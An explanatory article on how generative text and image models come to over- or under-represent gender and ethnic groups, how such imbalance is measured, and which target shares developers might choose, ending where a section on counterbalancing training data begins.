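# Counterbalancing data and overcorrection in generative models

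## How generative models come to show some groups more than others, and how this is measured

Generative models are computer programs that produce text or images on request. Many requests call for a person without describing one, such as "a story about an engineer" or "a photo of a nurse". The model then has to supply a gender, usually a name, and in a picture a skin colour, and over thousands of such requests some groups appear more often than others. One remedy is for developers to train the model further on counterbalancing data, which is text or images that favour the group it has shown too rarely. This can lead to overcorrection, in which that group crowds out the others or turns up in scenes where the request or the historical record already determines who should appear.

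Some generative models show men more often than women, and others do the reverse. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, made the main character a man in 82 percent of its stories, while all ten newer models in the study chose women more often than men.

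Researchers can ask how often a group appears, how the text or picture portrays its members, and whether the prompt left any room for a correction. Most of the research counts appearances, which can answer only the first of these questions.

### Where the frequencies come from

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, developers run huge amounts of text through the model and have it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a higher probability. Suppose "the engineer said that" is followed by "he" 70 percent of the time and "she" 30 percent. Predicting those percentages gives the lowest error, so training pushes the model towards them without anyone writing a rule about engineers.

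Training text does not necessarily reflect the makeup of the workforce. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined Dolma, the collection of about three trillion tokens used to train the first OLMo model. OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the models. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers drew 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that also named the occupation. Female words outnumbered male ones for only 28 occupations. The model trained on this text under-represented women in much the same pattern, but slightly more strongly.

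Pretraining is only the first stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of a later member of the family from start to finish. The model was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on mathematics, code and question answering, and a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests.

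Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example answers, about 2.1 million of them for the conversational version of Olmo 3. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and the kinds that score well become more likely. These stages can change the gender balance of the model's output without explicitly addressing gender. For example, if the preferred stories happen to feature women more often than the rejected ones, preference tuning can unintentionally raise the share of women in the model's stories.

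Continual pretraining comes up often in work on counterbalancing. *DataSculpt*, a 2024 work on training data for long documents, defines it as further training of an already trained model with the same next-token prediction objective. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of such methods, explains that the new text is unlabelled and often comes from a different domain. The known danger is forgetting, since updates that fit the new text can overwrite what the model learned from the old. The common precaution is to mix some of the original training text back in, but this also brings back the old frequencies that counterbalancing is meant to change. "Fine-tuning" is a looser term that covers almost any further training on a smaller, targeted set.

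Image generators learn from pictures paired with captions. Stable Diffusion, an openly available model, learned from a scraped collection with 2.3 billion English-language pairs. It makes each image by refining random noise into a picture that fits the prompt, so the same prompt gives a different person each time the noise changes. A portrait can leave a person's gender open much less easily than a story can.

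### How the choice falls when the prompt names no one

At each step of a story, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. The first name or pronoun drawn for a character settles the character's gender, and the rest of the story builds on it, so later pronouns almost always match. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, similarly treat the choice of a name as a single decision that carries through the whole story. A name often settles the character's presumed ethnicity too.

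The random draw that picks each word has a setting called temperature. The software raises each word's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At temperature 1, a 70/30 split between "he" and "she" stays 70/30. At 0.5 it becomes about 84/16, and close to zero the draw almost always picks "he". A moderate lean in a model's probabilities can therefore become an extreme one in its output. Two studies of the same model may also report different shares only because they used different temperatures.

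Post-training can also increase a model's skew toward some groups. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3 through the stages of post-training on 15 tasks and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The two finished assistants kept only 34 and 38 percent of the base model's variety. In the version that reasons at length before answering, nearly all the loss came during supervised fine-tuning on example answers from just two teacher models. The conversational version, trained on more mixed examples, lost less at that stage and more during preference tuning. The study measured differences in meaning generally, not gender, so it shows a mechanism but not which gender it would favor.

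Part of the cause may be that the people who rate answers tend to prefer those the base model was already likely to produce. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites that finding, but adds that narrower output is not inevitable and that some models' output is more varied than the data it should match. Where narrowing occurs, it could turn a 70/30 split between two groups into 95/5, and which group ends up with 95% depends on what else the training rewards.

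### What representational imbalance is, and what it is not

A representational imbalance is a gap between how often a group appears in a model's outputs and how often it would appear under a stated standard. If 30 percent of the engineers a model depicts are women, then women are underrepresented relative to equal shares but overrepresented relative to the US workforce, where about 15 percent of engineers are women. A claim of imbalance therefore has no definite meaning without a standard, and a good deal of argument about bias in models comes from leaving the standard out.

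Showing some groups more often than others is different from treating people unequally when the prompt already names their group. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) built their study, *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, around this distinction. In their "gender-given" condition, the prompt asks for a story about, for example, a female mechanic with no university degree, and they compare it with the story about her male counterpart. In the "gender-assumed" condition, the prompt leaves the gender out, and they measure how often the model makes the mechanic a woman.

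Correcting how often a model shows each gender does not by itself correct how it portrays them. In the data, when the prompt stated the gender, post-training made the content of stories about men more varied but did much less for stories about women. This difference largely disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

In the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) list harms that include erasure (a group goes missing), stereotyping and misrepresentation, and distinguish them from direct discrimination, such as bias in screening job applicants. The share of a model's outputs that show a group is mainly evidence about erasure. It is weak evidence about stereotyping and no evidence about how the same model would rank two real CVs.

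Poor accuracy for a group is a separate problem from how often a model shows that group, though the terminology can confuse the two. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses "representation bias" to mean that training data include too few examples from some part of the population, so the system performs badly for it. Its example is a medical data set in which pregnant people make up 5 percent of the patients. Even perfect sampling leaves few cases to learn from. Adding data about the group resembles counterbalancing, but here success means fewer mistakes about pregnant patients, regardless of how often a generated patient is pregnant.

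### The measures

The basic quantity is the output share. For one occupation and two genders,

output share of women = women / (women + men),

where the counts come from many independent responses to a prompt that names no gender. Some studies give the male-to-female ratio instead, men divided by women. It carries the same information but behaves badly in averages. An occupation with four men to each woman has a ratio of 4, its mirror image has 0.25, and the mean of the two is 2.1, which looks like a surplus of men where there is none. If no women appear, the ratio does not exist.

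Odds ratios from regression models also need careful interpretation, because the same ratio can mean different changes in the share of women. The odds of a woman are the number of women divided by the number of men. An odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds, which raises a share of 50 percent to 67 percent but a share of 10 percent to only 18 percent.

To compare outputs with a benchmark, such as workforce statistics, the simplest figure is the average deviation. Chen and colleagues compute it for men's shares; for women's it is

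average deviation = mean over occupations of (output share − benchmark share).

A positive value means more women than in the benchmark. Because the measure keeps the sign, surpluses and deficits cancel. Thaler and colleagues drop the sign and average the distances, which prevents the cancelling but loses the direction of the gap. Measured from an even split, their base model scores 0.35 and its fully post-trained version 0.25. Post-training took the model from under-representing women to over-representing them in most occupations, which the lower score doesn't show. The unsigned figure is therefore the wrong one to report alone when the concern is overcorrection.

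Amplification compares outputs with the training data instead of with the world. A model amplifies an imbalance when its outputs are more skewed than the data it learned from. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, use the formula

amplification = |output share − 50| − |training share − 50|,

with both shares in percent. In their example women are 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent in the generated ones, so the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The formula has a blind spot. If the output share had gone from 25 to 75 percent, it would give zero, although the imbalance had completely reversed. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations that change sides, which is sensible for their purpose but removes the very cases that matter for overcorrection.

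A group's share of the training data is hard to determine because captions often state a gender where test prompts do not. Among images of engineers whose captions state no gender, only 10 percent show women, and compared with that figure, the model does not amplify the imbalance.

An average over occupations cannot tell a general rise in women's share from a change in how sharply the model separates "women's jobs" from "men's jobs". A regression can. Plot each occupation as a point, with its benchmark share along the bottom and its output share up the side, and fit a line:

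output share = middle benchmark share + level shift + slope × (benchmark share − middle benchmark share).

The level shift is the distance between the line and the benchmark at a mid-range occupation. The slope shows how strongly the model's shares follow the differences between occupations. At a slope of one, a ten-point difference in the workforce appears as a ten-point difference in the stories, and at a slope above one, the model exaggerates the difference.

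van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, applied this method to more than 1.5 million fictional worker profiles from four models. They fit a logistic curve, since a straight line can run past 0 or 100 percent, and take the median occupation as the middle. Their framework names five patterns, extending an older scheme from research on image search:

- Reality: the outputs track the benchmark, with a shift near zero and a slope near one.
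- Stereotype exaggeration: the slope is above one, so segregated occupations look more segregated than they are.
- Stereotype reduction: the slope is below one, and skewed occupations look more even.
- Overrepresentation: the level shift is positive, and the group gains whatever the occupation.
- Underrepresentation: the level shift is negative.

A model can fall under two of these at once, since shift and slope vary separately. The term "reduction" also makes some cases sound better than they are. If a group hardly appears in any occupation, its line is flat and low, and the slope is well below one. In the audit, this was true of Black workers.

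The mean and the median can support opposite conclusions about representation, and either conclusion would be defensible. The same audit finds women modestly overrepresented on average across occupations but underrepresented by 6 points in the median occupation when it pools the four models.

The last family of measures concerns concentration, meaning how far a model gives the same answer every time for one prompt. The plainest is the share of the most common group. Entropy takes in all the groups:

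entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

where the p's are the groups' shares. It is zero when every character belongs to one group and reaches its maximum when all are equally common, which is 1 for two groups and 2 for four. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 and a 95/5 split 0.29.

For names, where the possibilities run to thousands, Mozo Quesada and colleagues use the probability that two characters drawn at random share a name:

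collision probability = sum over names of c(c − 1) / N(N − 1),

with c the number of characters who bear the name and N the number of characters in all. Across 20 models the average without any countermeasure was 7.3 percent, roughly what one would get if all the characters shared fourteen equally common names.

A wrong share means different things depending on how concentrated the model's outputs are. When every engineer in a thousand stories is a man, the model has in effect given all engineers a single label. When 40 percent of its lawyers are Black, compared with 5 percent in the workforce, it has spread its outputs over several groups but in the wrong proportions. Van der Linden and colleagues argue that the two call for different interventions. This seems right, because counterbalancing data may simply switch a near-certain choice from one group to another instead of producing a mix.

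### Two invented cases

In this example's benchmark, women are 80 percent of nurses, 45 percent of journalists and 25 percent of engineers. Each model writes 100 stories per occupation. All the figures are made up, and the slopes come from a straight line centred on the mean.

| Women's share (%) | Benchmark | Model A | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 80 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
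| Journalist | 45 | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Engineer | 25 | 20 | 15 | 45 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 45 | 75 |
| Average deviation | – | 0 | −5 | +25 |
| Slope | 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.95 |
| Average share of the commoner gender | 70 | 83 | 75 | 78 |

Model A's output describes 150 women and 150 men, but all the nurses are women, while 70% of the journalists and 80% of the engineers are men. The surplus of women among nurses offsets the deficits elsewhere, so the average deviation from the benchmark is zero. An auditor who checked only the overall ratio and the average deviation would pass the model. The slope of 1.5 and the share of the more common gender, which is well above the benchmark's, both reveal the pattern.

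After further training on stories about women, Model B's average rises by 30 points, from slightly below the benchmark to far above it, and journalists go from mostly men to mostly women. The occupations stay in the same order, with nurses first, then journalists, then engineers. Chen and colleagues measure order with Kendall's tau, which takes the number of occupation pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite order, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 both before and after the further training.

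The slope, on the other hand, has fallen. Some of the fall is arithmetic and is not evidence that stereotypes have weakened. The share for nurses started at 80 percent and could gain at most 20 points, while the shares for the other two occupations could rise further. A level shift and a change of slope are hard to separate when shares are close to 0 or 100 percent, as they often are in post-trained models.

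### What the labels can and cannot capture

All these formulas depend on sorting characters into groups, and the sorting has errors of its own. Pronouns are not always enough to identify a character's gender, because a story may have several characters or be told in the first person with no gendered pronoun. In one part of the study by Gadhia and colleagues, 15.9 percent of the texts were in the first person. They used a second language model to classify gender from all available cues. On stories where the prompt had set the gender, the model matched it in 90.5 percent, found no gender in 4 percent and gave the wrong one in 5.5 percent.

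Errors of this size pull extreme shares towards the middle. If they were equally common for both genders, a model that wrote only about women would be measured as writing about women about 94 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues inferred gender from the character's name and matched human labels in 98.8 percent of 3,000 stories. This is more accurate, but a name classifier depends on how well its lists cover the names that models often use.

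Auditors also exclude some outputs. Thaler and colleagues discarded every text that contained both male and female words, or neither. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single face whose gender was predicted with at least 90 percent confidence. The reported shares therefore describe only the remaining outputs, and an image of an androgynous engineer or a story that never mentions gender is left out of both the numerator and the denominator.

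van der Linden and colleagues avoid the guesswork by having the model fill in a form with fields for gender and ethnicity. The labels are then explicit, at the cost of a prompt that raises the subject of ethnicity itself. A form may not produce the same people as a request for a story would.

A classifier or human rater labels the face in a generated image by how it looks, and there is no real person who could confirm or correct the label. Researchers often record perceived skin tone instead of ethnicity, but people of one ethnicity have many skin tones, and lighting alone can move a face from one band of a tone scale to the next. A generator could produce a wider range of skin tones without a wider range of ethnicities, and measuring tone alone would not reveal that the range of ethnicities had stayed the same.

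Most of the studies sort gender into two categories, mainly because the benchmark does, so they cannot measure how often non-binary people appear. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which measures representation by asking a judge yes-or-no questions about the protagonist, notes that "women" could be divided by race or by whether they are trans, and that the analyst chooses how finely to divide groups. This choice affects the verdict because a model whose characters are half White women and half Black men is evenly split by gender and by race but shows no Black women.

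The precision of a measured share depends on sample size, which gets too little attention. With 75 stories per occupation, as Chen and colleagues collected from each model, a true share of 50 percent can easily come out anywhere between 39 and 61 percent. With the 10,000 profiles that van der Linden and colleagues took from most of their models, the range narrows to about one percentage point either way. Averages over many occupations vary much less, so a claim about the general direction of a model's lean is usually safer than a claim about a single occupation, such as chefs or chemists. Small changes in the wording of the prompt can also shift the shares, and a larger sample does not correct for this.

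Nearly all of this work uses figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics as its benchmark, and these describe only employed people in one country in one year. The categories are broad, so Gadhia and colleagues had to match "scientist" with the whole of the life, physical and social sciences. The comparison also doesn't adjust for where or when a story is set, such as in Lagos or in 1890.

The racial categories cause a subtler problem. The Bureau treats Hispanic origin as separate from race, so a Hispanic worker is also White, Black or Asian in its tables, and the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Models almost always give a character a single label. A model that reproduced the workforce person for person but labeled its Hispanic workers only "Hispanic" would fall short of the White benchmark even though it left no one out. This probably explains part of the 31-point White deficit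 in the audit by van der Linden and colleagues, but the published averages are not enough to determine how much.

Both that audit and the study by Gadhia and colleagues use the labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not as a goal for models. Workforce shares reflect the history of who could enter which trade, so a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce that history in its stories.

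## What share a model should show: the possible equity targets

Labour statistics describe who works as an engineer, but a developer correcting a model must still choose the share it should show, known as the equity target. About 15 percent of US engineers are women. If half the engineers a model depicts are women, it overshoots by 35 percentage points when the target is the US workforce, and it meets the target when the target is equal shares. If the developer chose 75 percent to make up for decades of pictures of men, the model is 25 points short.

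There are five main candidates for the target. For a prompt that leaves gender open, they are:

- Mirroring: women's share of a stated population, such as people employed as engineers in the US in 2025.
- Parity: one divided by the number of groups, so 50 percent for two genders.
- Reparation: a share above parity for a group that institutions or earlier portrayals excluded.
- Context: a rule that gives each combination of prompt and foreseeable use its own share.
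- User's choice: whatever share the user states.

Some of these options come from research on search engines. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) described how image results for an occupation could exaggerate the stereotype, match the gender ratio of its workforce, or show men and women equally. They did not recommend one of these options, but argued that designers should know how their systems represent men and women and how this affects viewers.

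### What pictures do to viewers' beliefs

Most arguments for one target over another assume that pictures of workers change what people believe about the work. Experiments support this, though the effects are mostly small.

Kay and colleagues asked people in the US what percentage of workers in various occupations were women, hiding the question among others about education, growth and prestige. Two weeks later, the same people looked at a page of image results whose gender balance the researchers had manipulated, chose a picture for an imaginary business presentation, and answered again. With all shares in percent, the results fit the line

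later estimate = 7.4 + 0.80 × earlier estimate + 0.07 × women's share of the pictures.

Replacing a page of men with a page of women would therefore raise the estimate by 7 points, give or take about 5. Increasing the share of women on the page from 15 to 50 percent would raise it by about 2.5 points. People's first estimates were quite good, since the true shares accounted for about 72 percent of the variation in them.

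AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) tested balanced sets of generated pictures in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. In each of four survey experiments, US participants looked at six pictures, answered questions about each one, and then estimated a percentage. For accountants, mathematical scientists and tailors, one group saw six men and another saw three men and three women, and both estimated the share of men in the occupation. For chefs, dietitians and journalists, the pictures showed either six White people or one person from each of six racial groups. The other two experiments concerned beards among Middle Eastern men and headcovers among Middle Eastern women. A further 135 people answered each question without seeing any pictures.

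The varied sets lowered participants' estimates in all four experiments, compared with seeing no pictures. The uniform sets raised estimates in three experiments but had no significant effect on estimates of the share of White workers. Telling participants that an artist, not an AI, had made the pictures did not significantly change the results.

AlDahoul and colleagues describe the lower estimates as a reduction in bias, but they compared them with the estimates of people who saw no pictures, not with the true figures. If viewers already underestimated the share of men among tailors, for example, a balanced set would make their estimates less accurate and still count as a success. The participants had also just reported the perceived gender and race of six faces, so some may have guessed what the final question was about.

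Two other experiments tested only skewed pictures. In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) had 423 Americans look up 22 occupations each on either Google Images or Google News, while a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Everyone then rated each occupation on a scale from −1 (female) to 1 (male). Ignoring direction, the associations were 0.06 stronger in the image group than in either of the other groups. The image group also scored higher than the control group on a test of implicit associations between gender and science, and still did three days later. Its lead over the Google News group was not statistically significant, though, and the researchers call the implicit results only suggestive.

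In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed one group of participants pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85 percent of which showed White men. The pictures appeared three at a time for 1.5 seconds. A control group saw abstract patterns. Before and after viewing these images, participants repeatedly chose which of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager. The share of trials in which they chose the White man rose from 32 to 38 percent in the first group and fell from 28 to 27 percent in the control group. Only 44 percent of US financial managers are men, and Glickman and Sharot estimate that the White man was not the best answer, so the pictures probably made people less accurate.

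These findings are good evidence against exaggerating the stereotype, but they help much less in choosing between mirroring and parity, because the same small effect supports both. Someone who wants viewers to have accurate beliefs will conclude that the model should show 15 percent women engineers, while someone who wants to weaken the association between engineering and men will conclude that it should show 50 percent.

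All four studies recruited adults online, and none measured career choices or hiring. Kay and colleagues cite cultivation theory as a reason to expect small effects to add up. The theory holds that long exposure to television shapes beliefs about the world. Small effects could plausibly add up, but a single viewing after a two-week gap cannot test whether they do.

### Mirroring the population

The argument for mirroring, which means showing each group as often as it really occurs, is based on accuracy. People who see many pictures of an occupation treat them, usually without thinking about it, as a sample of the people who do that work. A skewed sample leaves them with false beliefs, which a tool with millions of users should not spread.

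The pictures in Kay's experiment moved people's estimates even though they were not claims about occupations in general. A story about an engineer could do the same, so it is a weak objection that the story is not a claim about engineers in general. A better objection is that the false beliefs at stake are minor, since people's estimates are already good. Supporters can reply that mirroring may also require only a small change. In Google's image results from 2013, an occupation with 50 percent women in the workforce had about 45 percent women in the pictures.

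The deeper dispute is over whether accuracy should come first. Van der Linden and colleagues warn that outputs which match the workforce can make its inequalities look natural. But images that show equal numbers of men and women can also mislead. The same researchers mention "diversity washing", in which images suggest an inclusiveness that the real proportions lack. Someone who sees images in which half of engineers are women has less reason to ask why women hold only 15 percent of engineering jobs.

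Mirroring has been a common standard in research on image search. Pew Research Center (2018) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 105 occupations with the actual shares of men and women. The best-known example comes from a study by Kay and colleagues, reported by Langston (2015), in which women were 11 percent of the chief executives in Google's pictures and 27 percent of those in the US. A correction based on mirroring would have raised the share of women in the pictures to 27 percent and no higher.

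The share of men in generated images can correlate closely with workforce data without matching it. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.87 between the share of men in generated images and in US labour data. The generators still exaggerated the workforce's gender differences. In stereotypically female professions, the share of men was about 6 percentage points lower in the images than in the workforce.

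### Parity

AlDahoul and colleagues call equal representation "perhaps the most intuitive" target, and some researchers assume it without saying so. *Ethical-Lens*, a paper on safeguards for open image generators, cites pictures of doctors that show many more men than women as an example of bias, without comparing them to the medical workforce.

The best argument for parity is fairness between groups. A prompt that doesn't specify gender gives the model no reason to prefer a man or a woman, so each should have the same chance of appearing. Equal shares also benefit viewers, who can more easily imagine themselves in a job if they see people like themselves doing it.

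A critic will say that the occupation is itself a reason to show a woman, because someone who asks for a picture of a nurse may expect one, just as someone who asks for a beach expects sand without mentioning it. The two cases seem to differ, since sand is part of what makes a place a beach and being a woman is not part of what makes someone a nurse. But this difference shows only that the model may depict a male nurse, not that it should do so half the time.

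What counts as an equal chance also depends on how people are divided into categories, which is a far worse problem for race than for gender. The face data set that AlDahoul and colleagues used has seven racial categories, including East Asian and Southeast Asian. Equal shares would give those two groups 29 percent of the pictures between them. The researchers merged them into a single Asian category, which left six categories and reduced the combined share to 17 percent. Defenders of parity can agree on a list of categories in advance, but the target shares would still depend heavily on who writes the list.

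The experiments measured viewers' estimates and associations, but not their ambitions. Van der Linden and colleagues cite separate research in which role models who defied a stereotype increased people's motivation and confidence. It is an open question whether an invented engineer in a generated picture can have the same effect.

Parity may also make pictures seem less suitable. When Kay and colleagues asked people how well a page of search results matched an occupation, they gave higher ratings to pages that fit the stereotype. The researchers expected this difference to shrink if people got used to seeing a more even mix.

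### Algorithmic reparation

Parity changes what a model shows from now on but does not remedy past exclusion. In *Algorithmic Reparation*, Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) argue that designers should replace parity with redress for groups that society has held back. Their main examples are systems that make decisions about real people.

One of these is a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. It did not use applicants' stated gender, but it was trained on ten years of hiring data from a mostly male company and lowered the scores of people who had attended women's colleges. Amazon eventually dropped it. Davis and colleagues say the tool should have openly considered gender and raised the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants. If that proved impossible, they would keep machine learning out of hiring.

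They argue that no neutral option exists, because any way of distributing resources reduces an existing inequality, increases it or keeps it in place. Treating everyone alike keeps inequality in place, since people start from unequal positions, which the data record. Designers have a moral duty to reduce inequality, so they should direct more resources to people who have had less.

Each step is harder to defend for stories and pictures than for hiring. Software that favours women applicants gives particular women work, a resource that a generated picture of a woman engineer does not provide. Davis and colleagues can answer that they count harms of representation as well as material ones, and that a group can lose standing when people rarely see it in respected roles.

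The claim that equal treatment preserves inequality also needs adjusting, because some models no longer under-represent the group in question. The ten newer language models that Chen and colleagues tested chose women more often than men. For those models, the exclusion is in existing books and pictures. A supporter can reply that people still read and see these works, so new material should compensate for them.

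The duty to repair raises the question of who owes what to whom. Courts normally require an identifiable wrongdoer and victim. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement because the harms they consider are spread across institutions and often have neither. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, calls the reparative approach a compelling alternative to fairness but notes that the definition of reparations is philosophically contested.

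A developer would also need a number, and Davis and colleagues give no percentage for generated people. One way to get one is to require that old and new pictures together reach parity:

target = parity share + (old pictures / new pictures) × (parity share − old share).

Suppose women are 25 percent of the engineers in existing pictures, and the goal is 50 percent across existing and new pictures combined. If the model will produce as many pictures as already exist, its target is 75 percent. If it will produce half as many, the target is 100 percent, and if it will produce fewer than that, even 100 percent is not enough. As the number of new pictures grows, the target falls towards 50 percent.

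The formula at least gives reparation an end point. Davis and colleagues would probably find it too narrow, because they think institutions are still producing the inequality. Davis and Williams (2026) extend the wider argument in their book *The Injustice of Fairness*, which proposes basing algorithmic ethics on repair and redress instead of fairness.

### Context and the user's own wishes

A single target share for every use doesn't account for what the picture is for. Kay and colleagues point out that a businessperson preparing slides might want an accurate portrayal of a profession, while other users might prefer a caricature. The argument for a context-dependent target is that different uses carry different risks. In a report on the labour market, the main risk is misinforming the reader, while on a careers poster it is putting someone off the career. If the developer can tell the likely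 use from the request, they can set the target share to suit that use.

Pictures get reused, so the careers poster may end up illustrating a news article, but this is a problem for every target. A more serious worry is that someone at the company has to decide which risk matters most in each setting. Supporters can reply that choosing a fixed share takes the same kind of judgment, only made once and less visibly. Munson, who co-wrote the image-search study, told the University of Washington (2015) that designers might reach a range of conclusions, but that he would feel better if they were "making conscious choices".

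The hardest objection is that many requests don't indicate how the output will be used. For a prompt that contains only the word "engineer", the developer still has to choose mirroring, parity or reparation as the default.

Leaving the decision to users has the same difficulty, since someone who says nothing about gender has not set a target. When users do state one, there is a strong argument for following it, because they know what the picture is for and are responsible for how they use it. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, built their method around a "user-defined target distribution" because equal shares may not always be ideal. In one test, they aimed for 75 percent young people and 25 percent old.

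However, the people who see a generated picture are often not the ones who requested it. Glickman and Sharot note that many people come across these images passively, on social media and news sites. Users may also prefer pictures that fit the stereotype, as the ratings in Kay's study suggest, but those ratings are weak evidence because participants were judging how well pictures matched a search term, not what share of women they wanted to see.

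### Five requests compared

The table applies each target to five requests. Percentages are women's shares.

| Request | Mirroring | Parity | Reparation | Context | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer | 15% in the US | 50% | Above 50% | Lower for a labour report, higher for a careers poster | None stated |
| A nurse | A large majority | 50% | Unclear | Depends on the use | None stated |
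| A chief executive in Kenya | The Kenyan figure | 50% | Above 50% | The Kenyan figure for a business report | Sets the country only |
| A patient, for medical training | Patients with the condition | Equal shares | More of those whom textbooks left out | Enough of each group to learn from | The teacher's specification |
| A children's story about an inventor | Working inventors | 50% | Above 50% | Probably near parity | A parent may specify |

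Parity raises women's share among engineers and lowers it among nurses. A developer who applied it only to occupations where women are scarce would be using a different target. Reparation gives no clear answer for nurses, because men are the smaller group but Davis and colleagues want to help groups with a history of disadvantage. Guilbeault and colleagues view the harm differently and say biased images may also hurt men in caring occupations.

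The US figure of 27 percent is irrelevant to the chief executive in Kenya. Race is a bigger problem than gender here, because if a developer applied equal shares of the six racial categories that AlDahoul and colleagues used, only one in six Kenyan executives would be Black. A prompt that names the country already gives a good deal of information about who should appear, much as one with a historical setting does.

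Medical training is the clearest case for a target that depends on use. *A Practical Guide to Avoiding Biased Communication in Reproductive Biology* cites an analysis of 6,044 gendered images in anatomy textbooks, which found that the books treated men as the norm and showed women mainly in sections on reproduction. More images of women would improve these books under any of the targets, but the right number depends on what students need to recognise.

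*Recognition of Genetic Conditions After Learning With Images* reports an experiment on teaching people to identify genetic syndromes from faces. Before the lesson, more than 70 percent of respondents were unsure how age, ancestry and gender affect the facial features of one of the syndromes. If all the training pictures showed people of one ancestry, learners could mistake features common in that population for signs of the syndrome. Pictures that mirrored real-world shares would include few patients from small groups.

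The case for mirroring is weakest for the children's story, because a story does not have to describe the current workforce and its readers will not join it for years. Glickman and Sharot are especially concerned about children, whose ideas about the world are easier to change. They tested only adults, so this concern is a reason for caution rather than a finding.

### Which population and which groups

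A developer who chooses mirroring must still decide which population to mirror. In US data, women are 48 percent of the broad category that includes scientists. According to *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), women are about 20 percent of physicists, 50 percent of biologists and 75 percent of psychologists. A model that showed women as half of each group would overshoot by 30 percentage points for physicists, match the figure for biologists and fall 25 points short for psychologists. The country also matters. Glickman and Sharot put men at 44 percent of financial managers in the US but about half in the UK.

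Both mirroring and parity are hard to apply to non-binary people. US labour statistics count only women and men, so they provide no non-binary workforce share for a model to mirror. Parity among three genders would make a third of all depicted engineers non-binary, far more than in any real population. A story can state that a character is non-binary, but Shen and colleagues note that representing a non-binary identity visually is not simple.

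Parity between ethnic groups is hard to define when some people have mixed ethnicity. If a person with a Black parent and an Asian parent counts towards both groups, the shares add up to more than 100 percent. If each pairing has its own category, six groups become 21 categories, 15 of them mixed, and equal shares would make 71 percent of generated people mixed.

Combining characteristics also multiplies the number of groups. AlDahoul and colleagues aimed for equal shares of twelve combinations of race and gender, about 8 percent each. Adding four age bands would make 48 combinations of about 2 percent each, and a developer would need thousands of pictures to check those shares.

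A model that ignores combinations of attributes could meet any of the targets for gender and still show young women and older men. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US Census data show no systematic age difference. They also had ChatGPT generate about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, and it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average, according to Nature Asia.

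Vethman and colleagues (2025) report a broader criticism that treating intersectionality as a matter of balancing subgroups is too narrow and technical. The concept comes from Black feminist work on how forms of discrimination such as racism and sexism combine, which equal representation of subgroups in a model's outputs does not address.

### Each prompt or the total

A target can apply to each prompt separately or to all of a model's outputs together. In their 2024 study, Guilbeault and colleagues matched 685 occupations with US labour data. Counting each occupation once, the average share of men is about 54 percent. A model that matched the real share of men in each occupation would therefore be within 4 points of parity overall, even though 85 percent of its engineers would be men. A developer who wants parity only in the total would have little to correct, but one who wants it for each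 prompt would have to change almost every occupation.

The total also depends on what people ask for. Suppose a model exactly matches the workforce in the invented benchmark from the previous section, so that women are 80 percent of the nurses it generates and 25 percent of the engineers. If users ask for engineers three times as often as nurses, women will be 39 percent of all the people generated. If users ask for nurses three times as often as engineers, women will be 66 percent. The model is the same in both cases, so a developer with a target for the total would have to keep adjusting the model as users' requests changed.

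Applying the target to each prompt avoids this, but it does not guarantee a mix in the few pictures one person sees. Many image generators return four pictures at a time. If each picture has an independent 50 percent chance of showing a woman, one set in eight will show only men or only women. A developer can prevent this by requiring two men and two women in every set. That rule does not help a user who asks for a single picture, which will show either a man or a woman whatever the target is.

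## Counterbalancing data in language models

Suppose a developer wants half of the engineers in a model's stories to be women, but the model makes most of them men. One option is to change the text the model learns from. The developer can edit the whole collection before pretraining, or leave it unchanged and train the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of texts.

### Six ways to change the text

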